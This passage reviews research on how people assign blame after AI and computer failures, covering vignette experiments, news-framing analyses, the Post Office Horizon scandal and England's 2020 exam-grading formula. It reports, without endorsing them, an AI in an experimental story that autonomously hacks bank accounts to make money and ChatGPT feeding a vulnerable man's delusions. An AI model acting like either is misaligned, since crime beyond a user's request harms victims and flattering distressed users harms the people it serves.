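Participants did not judge innocent instructions equally either. Brown received an average of 50 points for telling an AI to make money, but the AI received only 26 for telling Brown to do so, less than Awad's participants gave a passenger in a fully automated car. People may expect someone who gives a powerful system a vague task to think about what it might do. Participants disagreed widely about Brown, though. The standard deviation was 31 points, which means many of them must have given Brown much more or much less than 50.

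### Adding the developer to the story

In the first three studies, participants could rate only Brown and the AI. Study 4, with a final sample of 159, added the company that developed the system as a third option. In one version, the developer's own tests had shown that the AI could suggest attacks on banks, but the company released it anyway to get ahead of competitors, and Brown ordered the hack. In the other, the developer had not tested the system adequately, and Brown asked only for money.

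When Brown ordered the hack, people gave him 88 points for blame, the developer 78 and the AI 49. When he made the innocent request, they gave the developer 82, the AI 68 and Brown 36. So people do not necessarily blame only the machine when they can also blame the company behind it. They blamed the developer about equally for ignoring a known danger and for failing to look for one.

When the request was innocent, Brown's blame was lower in the study that included the developer (36) than in the one that did not (50), while the AI's did not change significantly. The drop is surprising because the new story added a reason to blame Brown. He had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised, although the developer said that users should watch it. But the drop was only just statistically significant, and the two groups read slightly different stories at different times.

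Carro and Lagnado say that these results count against the responsibility gap, since people still hold humans responsible when an AI acts autonomously. The results suggest that the public will look for a human to blame. But Matthias's argument was about whether any human deserves the blame, and a survey of opinions cannot settle that. The developers in Study 4 were also plainly at fault, so a fairer test would describe a company that ran every reasonable check and still failed to foresee the crime.

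In Study 5, another 160 people read that the AI had two parts, a language model that planned the hack and an "agentic tool" that carried it out. When Brown's request was innocent, people gave the tool 79 points for blame and the language model 70. They gave Brown 28, compared with 50 when the AI was a single system. The ratings did not have to add up to a fixed total, so participants could blame the machine more without blaming Brown less. The more detailed description of the machine may have drawn their attention away from him. When Brown ordered the hack, the description made almost no difference to how much people blamed him.

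### Why the results conflict

Much of the conflict arises because the studies make different comparisons. Awad and Levine's main result compares a machine with the human who shares control of it, while Franklin and colleagues compare a machine driving alone with a human driving alone. Awad and Levine's second study also includes the latter comparison, and a lone human and a lone machine that failed to avoid a pedestrian each received 76 points. People may therefore judge a machine about as harshly as a human, or slightly more harshly, when each drives alone, but still put more of the blame on the human when the two share control.

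The user's task also matters. In Awad's work, the human supervisor was supposed to catch the car's mistakes. Brown had no such duty in the first studies, which may be why people blamed him less than the AI.

Differences in what the studies compared do not explain all of their disagreements. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed a machine more than a human in the same role, while Carro and Lagnado found that people blamed the machine much less. The type of harm probably matters here, since a car crash is usually an accident and hacking hundreds of bank accounts is deliberate. That fits Hidalgo's finding that people excuse humans for accidents and condemn them for deliberate acts. Bigman's results on discrimination also fit this pattern, but those of Surdel and colleagues do not.

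In Study 4, people blamed the developer more than the AI when the AI had chosen the crime. Hidalgo and colleagues similarly found that handing work to an AI tends to concentrate responsibility higher up the chain of command. But in the studies by Bigman and colleagues, people were less likely to find a company legally liable when its algorithm discriminated than when an employee did. These findings are compatible, because a company may receive more blame than its machine but less than it would have received if its staff had done the same thing. For a company deciding whether to automate, the comparison with staff matters more because it affects what the company will have to pay.

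*The Conflict Between People's Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems* (Lima, Cha and colleagues, 2021) found that people wanted to punish automated agents even though they did not think the agents had mental states. The same people doubted that punishment would deter the machines or give victims retribution. They were also unwilling to let machines own assets, which would leave victims unable to collect compensation from them.

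### What invented stories leave out

Participants in these experiments know that nobody has died and that their ratings will cost nobody any money. Awad and Levine add that news of a real crash comes with upsetting details and other people's opinions, both of which can change a judgement. Hidalgo and colleagues reply that most people will learn about machines' failures from stories in the news or on social media, much as their participants did. That is a good reason to use vignettes to study first impressions, but it applies less well to courts, where jurors hear evidence for days, argue with one another and may have to assign percentages of fault that add up to 100.

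The stories also remove doubt about facts that are usually disputed after a real accident. Participants are told that the driver could have swerved or that the developer skipped its tests, which a real company might deny for years. The researchers also choose whom participants can blame. If Carro and Lagnado had stopped after Study 3, their results would have suggested that the public mainly blames the AI when it chooses the crime, because they had not yet asked participants about the developer.

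None of these studies followed the same people from before a real system's failure until after it. They can show how people divide blame after a failure, but not whether people who blame a machine used to see it as an oracle.

Finally, a story's wording may favour one answer. Participants in Study 1 read that the AI "took the initiative" and chose the hack "autonomously", and that Brown had not asked it to commit any crime. Some of the AI's 78 points may reflect agreement with the narrator. Testing a version that said only that the software transferred the money after Brown's request would help show how many.

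## How news reports describe AI, and whether the wording changes judgements

Journalists face the same choice of words as Carro and Lagnado did in their story about the bank. Critics say reporters too often describe the machine as if it had acted alone, and that this protects the companies behind it. Content analyses, which count features of published texts, can show how often news reports describe AI as an agent, but not how readers interpret the wording. Researchers test that with experiments in which people read differently worded versions of the same story and then judge who was responsible.

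### Chatbots that "admit" and "apologise"

Jacob Irwin, a 30-year-old man on the autism spectrum, came to believe while talking to ChatGPT that he had discovered a way to travel faster than light. The chatbot encouraged the idea and told him he was fine when he showed signs of distress. He went to hospital several times with manic episodes. His mother later asked ChatGPT to "please self-report what went wrong". In July 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* notified its subscribers of the reply with the words "ChatGPT admitted to fueling a man's delusions".

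*Stop Pretending Chatbots Have Feelings*, an essay in the newsletter The Present Age, argues that ChatGPT admitted nothing. A language model produces text that fits its prompt, so when asked to report what went wrong, it writes something that looks like a confession. The essay also criticizes an NBC News headline from the same month, "AI chatbot Grok issues apology for antisemitic posts". Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, had produced posts praising Hitler. According to the essay, the apology came from xAI, and NBC wrongly attributed it to Grok. The *Journal* made a different mistake. ChatGPT did produce the words, but the notification presented them as self-knowledge.

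Headlines like the *Journal*'s combine culprit framing with oracle framing, because they blame the chatbot and also treat its account of what it did wrong as reliable. ChatGPT's reply is poor evidence about the cause. Irwin's mother asked a question that assumed something had gone wrong, and the chatbot might have produced a similar apology if nothing had. Records of the conversations and of the company's safety tests would be much better evidence.

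The *Journal*'s article did examine OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. As the essay acknowledges, the reporter quoted Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI employee, who said that work on chatbots' flattery of users was "being traded off against shipping new models". In April, OpenAI had announced that it was withdrawing changes that made its model too agreeable. Irwin's harmful conversations took place in May. Subscribers who read only the notification learned none of this. A critic picked these two headlines because they were bad, so they are not evidence of how common such wording is.

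### How often the news describes AI as an agent

Estimates of how many news articles describe AI in human terms range from 88% to less than 1%, mostly because researchers count different things. The high figure comes from hand coding, in which people read texts and label them according to written rules. *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language* (2025) used this method and also found such descriptions in 74% of research abstracts from a leading conference on language technology. A single phrase in a long article may be enough for the article to be counted.

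Nguyen and Wischnewski (2026), in *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media*, distinguished between describing AI as acting and describing it as thinking. They collected 18,032 English-language articles about AI from 15 news outlets, published between 2022 and 2024. Software picked out the 1,631 articles that were mainly about language models, and then the 2,188 sentences in which a model was the grammatical subject. Human coders decided which of these sentences presented the model as an agent. The coders agreed fairly well (0.76, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce).

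Of the articles about language models, 742 (45.5%) presented the technology as an agent, but only 144 (8.8%) described it as having a mind. For example, "ChatGPT wrote the essay" would present it as an agent, and "ChatGPT understood the question" would also describe it as having a mind. Those 144 articles make up 0.8% of all the AI coverage in the collection. Nguyen and Wischnewski found no article that described a model as having feelings. In Gray and colleagues' terms for mind perception, the reporters gave language models some agency but no experience.

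Some journalists in the collection used human-like wording when repeating companies' claims, some used it as convenient shorthand, and others used it to criticise the technology, for instance by calling chatbots "bullshitters". The share of articles with mental wording differed between outlets but not significantly between regions of the world. *The New York Times*, Singapore's *Straits Times* and the news agency AFP used it disproportionately often. Explicit corrections were uncommon, with only about 6% of the sentences that had a language model as their subject denying that it had some ability to act.

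Searches for particular verbs also find little human-like language. Jeanine Aune, Jo Mackiewicz and two colleagues searched News on the Web, a database of more than 20 billion words of news from 20 countries, for "AI" or "ChatGPT" next to verbs such as "needs", "learns", "means" and "understands". *Iowa State University researchers dive into language that humanizes AI systems* (Draisey, 2026) reports that the pairings were rarer than the team had assumed. Many of those they did find were not human-like. AI needs electricity in the same way that a fridge does, and "means" in "AI means fewer jobs" refers to a consequence, not an intention.

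A search based on a list of mental verbs could also miss the headlines that critics complain about, because "admitted" and "issues apology" describe speech, not thought.

### Looking for roles instead of words

Frame semantics avoids part of this problem by identifying the role AI plays in a sentence. A frame is a typical situation with a set of roles. In the question "Why are artists warning against using AI-generated images?", the word "warning" calls up a frame in which the artists are the speaker and the use of AI images is the topic. In "the AI warned its users", the AI is the speaker.

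Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, used software to label the frames in 49,120 sentences about AI. Eighteen popular news sites published the sentences in the six months before and after OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. AI appeared as a thinker or speaker in 3.2% of the sentences before the launch and 2.3% afterwards. But the sites published over six times as many articles after the launch, so the number of such sentences rose from 190 to 1,011. Readers probably saw human-like descriptions of AI more often, even though these made up a smaller share of the coverage.

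Over the same period, the share of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7% to 44.8%. Two annotators read 400 sentences that contained such a frame, half from before the launch and half from after it. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%.

Reporters can therefore write about AI with more alarm without describing it as a mind more often, and without a particular disaster prompting the change. Part of the increase came from sentences about people using AI for fraud or abuse, so it is not necessarily a shift to culprit framing. Ryazanov and colleagues also found that the share of sentences about unspecified threats roughly doubled. Their software ignored pronouns, so it would have missed cases where a reporter named a chatbot and then wrote that "he" or "it" had lied.

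### Scoring a sentence with AnthroScore

Cheng, Gligorić and colleagues (2024), in *AnthroScore*, built a measure that needs no list of verbs. It uses a language model trained to guess missing words. A program removes the name of the technology from a sentence, and the model then estimates how likely each pronoun is to fill the gap. The score compares human pronouns such as "he" and "she" with non-human ones such as "it":

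A = ln(P(human pronouns) ÷ P(non-human pronouns))

Cheng and colleagues scored a sentence containing the words "the system must decide whether to admit it or reject it". With "the system" removed, this becomes "___ must decide whether to admit it or reject it". Suppose the model gives "he" a probability of 0.30, "she" 0.10 and "it" 0.05 (these numbers are invented). The human pronouns total 0.40, eight times the probability of "it", so the sentence's score is the natural logarithm of 8, or about 2.1. A score of 0 would mean that the two kinds of pronoun were equally likely, and a negative score would mean that "it" was more likely. A text's score is the average of its sentences' scores.

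Most sentences about technology score far below zero. The average in a random sample was −3.28, meaning non-human pronouns were about 27 times as likely as human ones. Cheng and colleagues found that 13,719 news headlines, including opening lines, from articles that cited research papers scored higher than research abstracts. Typical verbs in high-scoring news sentences were "say", "hire", "beat" and "fool", while those in low-scoring ones were "develop", "use" and "build". Scores for research papers had risen since 2007, but scores for headlines showed no significant trend.

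The score reflects how a sentence is built more than what it claims. One high-scoring example is a statement that large language models "don't actually think", which is the correction critics want journalists to make. A low-scoring example is a claim that DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has built models that can mimic human cognition. The models are the subject of a verb of thought in the first sentence, while in the second they are something a company builds. A newspaper could lower its average score by rephrasing its sentences and still exaggerate what AI can do.

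Cheng and colleagues note that the method depends on English pronouns. They consider their results a lower bound because the language model learned from texts already full of humanising metaphors. Other researchers have since applied the formula to public writing about AI in health care (*AI as We Describe It*, 2025). Lonke, Bloem and Sommerauer (2025) assembled 600 hand-labelled examples, *AnthroSet*, for testing such detectors.

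### Whom the papers hold responsible

An article whose headline scores high may still hold the company responsible. The *Journal*'s story about Irwin called ChatGPT's reply an admission but also quoted damaging evidence about OpenAI. *Framing Generative AI* (Lee and Park, 2026) examined how *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* reported ethical concerns about generative AI (systems that produce text or images), and directly coded whom the newspapers held responsible for causing and solving them. The newspapers attributed responsibility to society more often than to individuals.

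This result gives the critics only limited support. If articles mostly treat a harm as a problem for society, a company may escape attention even though nobody blames the machine. A focus on society can also be fair, because some problems, such as cheating in schools, need new rules as well as better products. It would be more useful to know how often articles about a particular failure name the company that released the system.

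The tone of coverage also varies with journalists' choice of sources. *Disappointment or hype?* (2026), a content analysis of three major American newspapers, found that their tone was generally cautious but more positive when developers or vendors were the only people discussing their own tools. This fits the possibility that portrayals of AI as oracle and as culprit come from different speakers.

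### Accident stories without AI

The best-known evidence that sentence structure affects blame comes from accidents that involved no AI. Fausey and Boroditsky (2010), in *How much for a transitive?*, gave 236 students a story about a restaurant fire. In one version Mrs. Smith "toppled the candle", and in the other "the candle toppled". Both versions described the same events in almost the same words, but the first made Mrs. Smith the subject of the verbs that described the damage.

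Students who read the agentive version blamed her more (4.8 against 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7) and wanted her to pay more of the $1,500 damage (an average of $935 against $689). In a second study, 179 students first learned how much blame an independent panel had given her. The agentive wording still raised the average payment from $578 to $731, so it seems to affect how much people think she should pay even when someone else has already decided how much blame she deserves.

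Fausey and Boroditsky then tested whether the wording still affected people's judgements when they saw the event for themselves. They asked 589 people about the 2004 Super Bowl show in which Justin Timberlake exposed Janet Jackson's breast. Some read that he "tore part of the bodice", and others that "part of the bodice tore". On average, readers of the first version assigned Timberlake 39% of the blame, and readers of the second assigned him 30%. The difference remained when participants also watched a video of the incident, either before or after reading about it.

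This effect has held up fairly well. *Preregistered direct replication of the linguistic frame effect* (Tonković, Vlašiček and Dumančić, 2022) repeated the two restaurant studies with the original English texts and with Croatian translations. It reproduced the results in English, but the Croatian results were mixed, according to FORRT's *Subtle linguistic cues influence perceived blame and financial liability*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications. The effect may not carry over from one language to another, since languages differ in how naturally their speakers describe accidents without naming a person.

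Judgements also influence wording. In *Does Linguistic Behavior Influence Blame and Punishment?*, people watched an event and described it in their own words. Those who thought the outcome was intentional were more likely to choose agentive verbs. Fausey and Boroditsky found that in old records of London's central criminal court, trials whose records contained "broke it" ended in a guilty verdict more often (76%) than those with "it broke" (70%). The phrase "broke it" may have swayed the jury, or witnesses may have used it more often about people who really were guilty. Similarly, a journalist who writes that a chatbot "lied" may already have decided that it was at fault.

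Even if this effect is reliable, we cannot infer from it how wording changes judgements about AI. The versions of the restaurant story differed in whether they mentioned a person's action, whereas a writer describing AI usually chooses between naming the machine as the agent and naming a person or company. A sentence such as "the chatbot gave dangerous advice" could increase blame for the chatbot, reduce blame for its maker, or both.

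### AI as an agent or as a tool

The sale of a portrait made with an AI program prompted one of the first direct tests of whether wording changes judgements. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold *Edmond de Belamy* for $432,500, more than forty times its estimate, after telling the public that the portrait "is not the product of a human mind". The French art collective Obvious had selected, printed and sold the portrait, which was apparently made with lightly adapted code that the 19-year-old artist Robbie Barrat had put online. Barrat received none of the money, which went to Obvious.

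For *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), Epstein, Levine and colleagues wrote a fictional story based on this case. About half of the roughly 320 participants read a story that described the AI as an artist in its own right, and the rest read one that described it as a human artist's tool. In some versions the work sold at a prestigious auction house, and in others it broke copyright law and led to a fine.

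When the story presented the AI as an agent, people held the AI and the technologist who had created the learning algorithm more responsible, and the human artist less responsible. They made the same shift when dividing $400,000 of prize money or fines between the humans. The wording affected credit and blame similarly, as the shift did not differ significantly between good and bad outcomes.

These results complicate the critics' claim. When the machine was presented as an agent, people held its user less responsible and its builder more responsible. A bank that buys a loan-scoring program is in the artist's position, and the software firm is in the technologist's. If people reason about loans as they do about art, "the system rejected you" should help the bank more than the software firm.

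Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, used a story in which a company's chatbot, Dr. A.I., gave dangerous health advice and many patients ended up in hospital. The wording presented the chatbot as either the agent or an instrument. The 122 students in the final sample rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients from 1 to 100.

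The average ratings did not differ between the two versions. Overall, the company received 70 points, the AI 49 and the patients 43. But these averages are a poor summary, because the students disagreed sharply about whether an AI can be responsible at all. Sixteen gave it 0 and eleven gave it 100. Petersen and Almor therefore used a statistical model based on the order of the ratings, which also accounted for each student's experience with AI. In that model, the agent wording lowered the company's responsibility ratings, especially among students with more experience, and raised the AI's ratings only among students with less experience.

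This is the most direct support for the claim that wording shields companies, but it is not strong. The result for the company was only narrowly statistically significant. The "more experienced" students were those above the group's average of 20 out of 100, so the study is little guide to how engineers or lawyers would respond. Students still blamed the company even in the version that made the chatbot the agent. Petersen and Almor go beyond their data when they warn that such wording can make people fail to hold companies accountable.

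Petersen (2025) also recorded readers' eye movements for his dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*. After reading texts that presented AI as an agent, people more easily processed sentences in which an AI was the subject of a verb that normally needs a living subject. These texts also led readers to assign AI more responsibility for both good and bad outcomes, and weakened a bias towards seeing an agent behind bad events more readily than behind good ones. If that bias applies to AI in ordinary life, people may see a machine as an object while it works and as an agent once it causes harm, even if no journalist encourages them to.

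When eye-tracking shows that a sentence has become easier to read, it suggests that repetition could make phrases such as "the AI wanted" feel normal. It does not show that the reader would award lower damages.

### Neutral explainers and a large null result

A much larger experiment than the Dr. A.I. study found little or no effect of wording. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed answers from 815 Americans. Most of them read seven or eight pages of edited articles explaining either language models or recommendation systems, which suggest films or products. Each set of articles had two versions, one that described the systems in human-like terms and one that used plain terms. For example, the human-like text about language models said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while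 the plain text referred to "the mechanisms behind them".

Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the responsibility of the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself for various harms, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also gave their views on AI replacing workers, humans losing control, safety testing and the technology's effect on society. The researchers measured the effect of the wording like this:

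effect of wording = (change after the human-like text) − (change after the plain text)

Ordinary significance tests can provide evidence for an effect, but a failure to find one may only mean that the study was too small. Hou and colleagues therefore used Bayes factors, which compare how well two explanations predict the data:

Bayes factor = probability of the data if there is an effect ÷ probability of the data if there is none

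Suppose a coin is either fair or weighted to land heads 80% of the time, and it lands heads five times in ten tosses. A fair coin does that about 25% of the time and the weighted coin less than 3% of the time, so the result is about nine times as likely if the coin is fair. That factor of nine is evidence that the coin is fair, not just a lack of evidence that it is weighted. Researchers usually treat a factor below 3 in either direction as inconclusive. The factor is not the probability that an explanation is true, which also depends on how plausible the explanation was beforehand.

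When Hou and colleagues combined the results for the two technologies, the Bayes factors favoured no effect of wording on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including all three measures of responsibility. The evidence was inconclusive for the remaining outcome, whether AI would match human teachers. For language models alone, the Bayes factors favoured no effect on the developer's responsibility but were inconclusive for the user's and the AI's.

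A separate group of 97 people read the "Doomsday" texts, which warned of catastrophic risks from AI. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change) and less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor of 37). A single reading session can therefore change some opinions about AI. Hou and colleagues conclude that a text's substance may matter more than its style.

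That conclusion is less secure for blame than for other opinions. Even the Doomsday texts did not noticeably change how people ranked the responsibility of users and developers, and the result for the AI was inconclusive. The experiment therefore showed that its questions about society and safety testing could detect a change, but not that its questions about responsibility could. People may have firm views on who should answer for a harm, or ranking three parties may be too crude to detect a small shift.

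Human-like wording does not reliably increase trust. Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, asked 862 people in Germany to read a news-style article about a chatbot that answered patients' questions better than doctors did. Some versions described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, others as precise and objective. The second, machine-like description increased trust, as did an emphasis on progress over risk. The effects were modest, but they match the finding of Logg and colleagues that people gave more weight to advice from an "algorithm". AI can gain authority from being described as a machine, so removing every "thinks" and "understands" from an article would not remove oracle framing.

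In a second experiment, 868 people talked to either "Kai", a chatbot with a human picture and a warm style, or "InfoBot", which had a chip icon and gave brief factual answers. The human-like design increased people's sense of being with somebody, which was associated with better evaluations. Warmth seems to help more in conversation than in an article, so findings about friendly chatbots may not hold for news reports.

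### Why the experiments disagree

Where the wording appeared probably explains much of the difference. Fausey and Boroditsky, like Petersen and Almor, changed the sentences that described the accident people were judging. Hou and colleagues changed general articles and then asked about other events, such as the chatbot with the wrong opening hours. For the wording to affect those judgements, participants would have had to carry an impression from an explainer over to an unrelated harm, which makes an effect much harder to produce. The design is also realistic, since people read many general articles about AI before they hear of any particular failure.

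Accident stories also leave more room for interpretation than an explainer about recommendation systems, which describes no mishap. A reader who learns that a candle toppled has to work out whether somebody was careless, and can use the verb as a hint.

Familiarity with AI may also influence how much wording changes judgements. Most students in the Dr. A.I. study reported very little experience with AI, with 0 the most common rating. Chatbots were far more familiar by 2026, when Hou and colleagues recruited their participants online. Familiarity may also explain a difference between two robot studies. Petersen and Almor describe one in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like when its description used the name Paul and the phrase "waits patiently". A later study with technology students did not reproduce the effect. However, experience does not protect people against every effect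 of wording, since the more experienced students in the Dr. A.I. study made the largest reductions in the responsibility they assigned to the company.

None of these experiments covers years of exposure. Hou and colleagues' participants spent an average of 38 minutes on the whole task, whereas a newspaper reader may see thousands of sentences in which AI decides, refuses or admits something. An effect too small to detect in 815 people could still matter if it built up over time or reached millions. But repetition could also weaken the effect. Few people now picture a classroom when they read "machine learning", and readers may come to read "ChatGPT says" the way they read "the clock says", without imagining a speaker. Researchers would have to follow the same readers for months to find out whether the effect grows or fades.

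### Does the wording shield companies?

Several findings count against the claim in The Present Age essay that human-like headlines create "a perfect shield" for companies. Participants in the Dr. A.I. study held the company more responsible than the chatbot, whichever version they read. In the art experiment, presenting AI as an agent increased the responsibility assigned to the algorithm's creator. Hou and colleagues found no sign that wording changed people's views of developers, even though their plain articles on recommendation systems followed the critics' advice to name who is acting. The human-like version described the systems as influencing what people buy, while the plain version said that "companies use them to strongly influence" these choices.

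Reporting what a company did probably matters more than choosing the right verb. Carro and Lagnado's participants blamed a developer that had not tested its system properly more than they blamed the AI. The essay also urges journalists to investigate testing, release decisions and business models, and this advice has better support than its list of words to avoid. "ChatGPT admitted" is still a bad headline because it misleads readers about where the evidence comes from, even if it doesn't affect blame.

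Wording could also protect companies by affecting what reporters investigate. A reporter who already has an apology from a chatbot may feel less need to demand an explanation from the company's executives. Readers would then judge the company leniently because they never learned what it did. These experiments could not detect this effect, because changing the verbs in a finished article doesn't show what the reporter failed to find out. Researchers could test for it by comparing reports of the same failure to see whether those that quote the chatbot's "confession" contain fewer questions to the company and fewer details about its decisions.

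## Four technology failures, before and after

Investigators can take years to find out what people knew and decided before a system failed, and by then most of the public has heard a simpler story. Four failures are now documented well enough to compare that story with what investigators found. The important facts in each case are what people claimed about the system beforehand, whom they first blamed when harm appeared, what investigators found and who bore the consequences.

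Two of the four systems were not AI in the modern sense. The Post Office's Horizon was conventional accounting software, and the model that graded English school-leavers in 2020 was a statistical formula. These two cases show how people treat a computer that has authority over other people, but what they show may not fully apply to systems that learn.

### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

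In 1999 Britain's state-owned Post Office began installing Horizon, software supplied by the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Self-employed sub-postmasters ran most branches, and the Post Office made them repay any money that went missing.

Horizon added up each branch's transactions to calculate how much cash the branch should hold. If the sub-postmaster counted less, the difference was a shortfall. A software error could create a shortfall when no cash was missing. In 2015 a screen froze while staff at a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, were recording a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and Horizon recorded the delivery four times. The branch then seemed to be missing £24,000 that it had never received.

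The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon was "robust". Many sub-postmasters who rang its helpline about shortfalls heard that nobody else had the problem. When they couldn't explain the shortfalls, the Post Office accused them of taking the money. Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting based on Horizon evidence, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). The Post Office brought most of these cases itself, as a private prosecutor.

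One of the defendants was Seema Misra, who ran a branch in Surrey. In 2010 a jury convicted her of stealing £74,609, and the judge sent her to prison while she was pregnant. Her lawyers had argued that Horizon might be at fault and had repeatedly asked for more of its data. After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped the case would dissuade other defendants from "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon".

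A change in the law had made such prosecutions easier. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone relying on computer evidence to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was working properly at the time and that any faults had not affected its output, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026), a House of Lords transcript. When the government consulted on changing the rule, the Post Office called it "somewhat onerous", according to the trade magazine Computer Weekly. Parliament repealed section 69 in 1999 on the advice of the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms.

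The repeal revived an older presumption that a machine was working properly unless someone produced evidence that it was not. Green (2023) explains in *Computer says guilty* that the defendant then had to show that the computer had gone wrong, whereas previously the prosecutor had to show that it had worked.

This presumption is weak in law. A defendant needs only a little contrary evidence to defeat it, and the prosecutor must then prove the computer's reliability to the criminal standard, according to *The presumption that computers are reliable*, an article in the barristers' magazine *Counsel*. But a sub-postmaster had little evidence beyond her own till and printouts. Fujitsu held the error records that might have helped her, and the Post Office often failed to disclose what it knew about faults. Many defendants also pleaded guilty to false accounting in the hope of avoiding a theft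 conviction or prison, so no court tested the Horizon figures in their cases.

People disagree about how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. According to the technology news site DIGIT, the government blamed deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence, and argued that no change to the presumption could stop a party from misleading a court. This argument has force because Fujitsu employees gave evidence in support of Horizon, and the Post Office could have called the same people under the old rule to show that the system worked. But the old rule would have obliged prosecutors to ask about faults in every case, including those of defendants who did not know of any. The Post Office's own complaint suggests that this duty had a practical effect.

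A group of 555 sub-postmasters eventually disproved the Post Office's claims in a civil case. Computer Weekly reports that in December 2019 the High Court found that computer errors had caused shortfalls the Post Office had blamed on the sub-postmasters. The judge, Peter Fraser, compared the company's defence of Horizon to "maintaining that the earth is flat". He also found that Fujitsu staff could alter a branch's accounts remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied.

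A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams then examined what people at the two companies had known. The first volume of its report, published in July 2025, dealt with the human impact, as Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* notes. Williams found that some Post Office employees, including senior ones, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, while the company "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". He also reported that at least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result of the scandal.

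Sub-postmasters bore most of the consequences. Some went to prison or bankrupt, and neighbours suspected them of stealing pensioners' money. Parliament overturned hundreds of convictions at once in 2024, and by mid-2025 taxpayers had paid more than £1 billion in compensation. Fujitsu has acknowledged a moral obligation to contribute. The police have warned that any trials of those responsible may not begin until 2028.

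### Where reform of the presumption stands

English criminal courts still presume that computers work properly. The Ministry of Justice restated the rule in January 2025 in *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, which asked the public for evidence on whether to change it. One option was to distinguish ordinary digital material, such as text messages and social media posts, from evidence that software generates. A shortfall calculated by Horizon would belong in the second group.

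Members of the House of Lords tried to bring back section 69 through Baroness Chakrabarti's amendment to UK Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill*. Ministers from both main parties have resisted such changes for the same reason. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* quotes a Conservative minister who said that almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent, and a Labour successor who warned of "unnecessary delays".

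They have a point, since a prosecutor who had to prove that every phone, breathalyser and shop till was working would finish far fewer cases. That is an argument against restoring section 69 in full, but when a computer's calculation is the main evidence that a crime took place, courts could still ask for proof that the computer was working.

In a March 2026 debate transcribed by Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish, who has campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said the government had treated the problem as "too hard to deal with". Baroness Kidron called the government's alternative, a change to court procedure, a "quick fix" and asked how somebody harmed by a glitch could prove it without access to the system.

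The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes the rules for criminal courts, discussed that alternative on 1 May. The committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record members' worries about the "potentially severe consequences" of requiring proof in every case that a computer worked. Members approved draft rules for ministers to show to the peers who had spoken in the debate. The drafts would not abolish the presumption. The committee's *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026) describes their modest purpose as encouraging compliance with conditions already in statute, such as the requirement to prove that information a person typed into a machine was accurate.

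Even these drafts did not make it into the next set of rules. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *12 June 2026 minutes* (2026) do not mention the subject. Its *Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), most of which took effect on 5 October, left the part on hearsay evidence unchanged. The presumption therefore appears to have survived into late 2026, almost seven years after the High Court's judgment.

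The Post Office has not entirely abandoned its old position either. Some sub-postmasters were convicted on the basis of Capture, a program that predated Horizon and ran on floppy disks. Lord Beamish told the Lords that the first of these cases was going to the Court of Appeal and that the Post Office was opposing it. The convicted woman had died, and her elderly husband was waiting for the result.

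### The 2020 exam grades

In March 2020 the British government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic. Pupils still needed grades, since universities use A-levels, the exams pupils take at 18, to choose their students. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have achieved and to rank the pupils in each subject. For most classes, Ofqual's formula then used the ranking but not the estimated grades.

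Ofqual first worked out how many of each grade a school should receive in a subject. Where all the pupils had earlier exam results on record, the calculation was:

share of a grade this year = school's past share + (share predicted for this year's pupils − share predicted for past pupils)

The predictions came from pupils' results at 16. Suppose 5% of a school's past chemistry pupils got the top grade, A*, when their results at 16 had predicted 4%. This year's class did better at 16, and its results predict 9%. The formula awards A* to 5 + (9 − 4) = 10% of the class. In a class of 20, the top two pupils in the teacher's ranking get an A*, and the third cannot, however good her work is. The same arithmetic applied to the lowest grades, so a pupil could fail partly because pupils at the same school had failed in earlier years.

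On results day, 13 August, the formula lowered about 39% of the A-level grades that teachers had submitted. Boris Johnson, then prime minister, called the results "robust" and "dependable for employers". Pupils protested outside the education department and blamed both the algorithm and the ministers defending it. The Scottish government had abandoned a similar system two days before England's results. England followed on 17 August, and pupils received their teachers' grades unless the formula's were higher.

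On 26 August Johnson told pupils at a school in Leicestershire that their grades had been "almost derailed by a mutant algorithm". Nobody has shown that the formula malfunctioned, and the results that angered people mostly followed from choices made by ministers and officials, rather than from the kind of accident that "mutant" implies.

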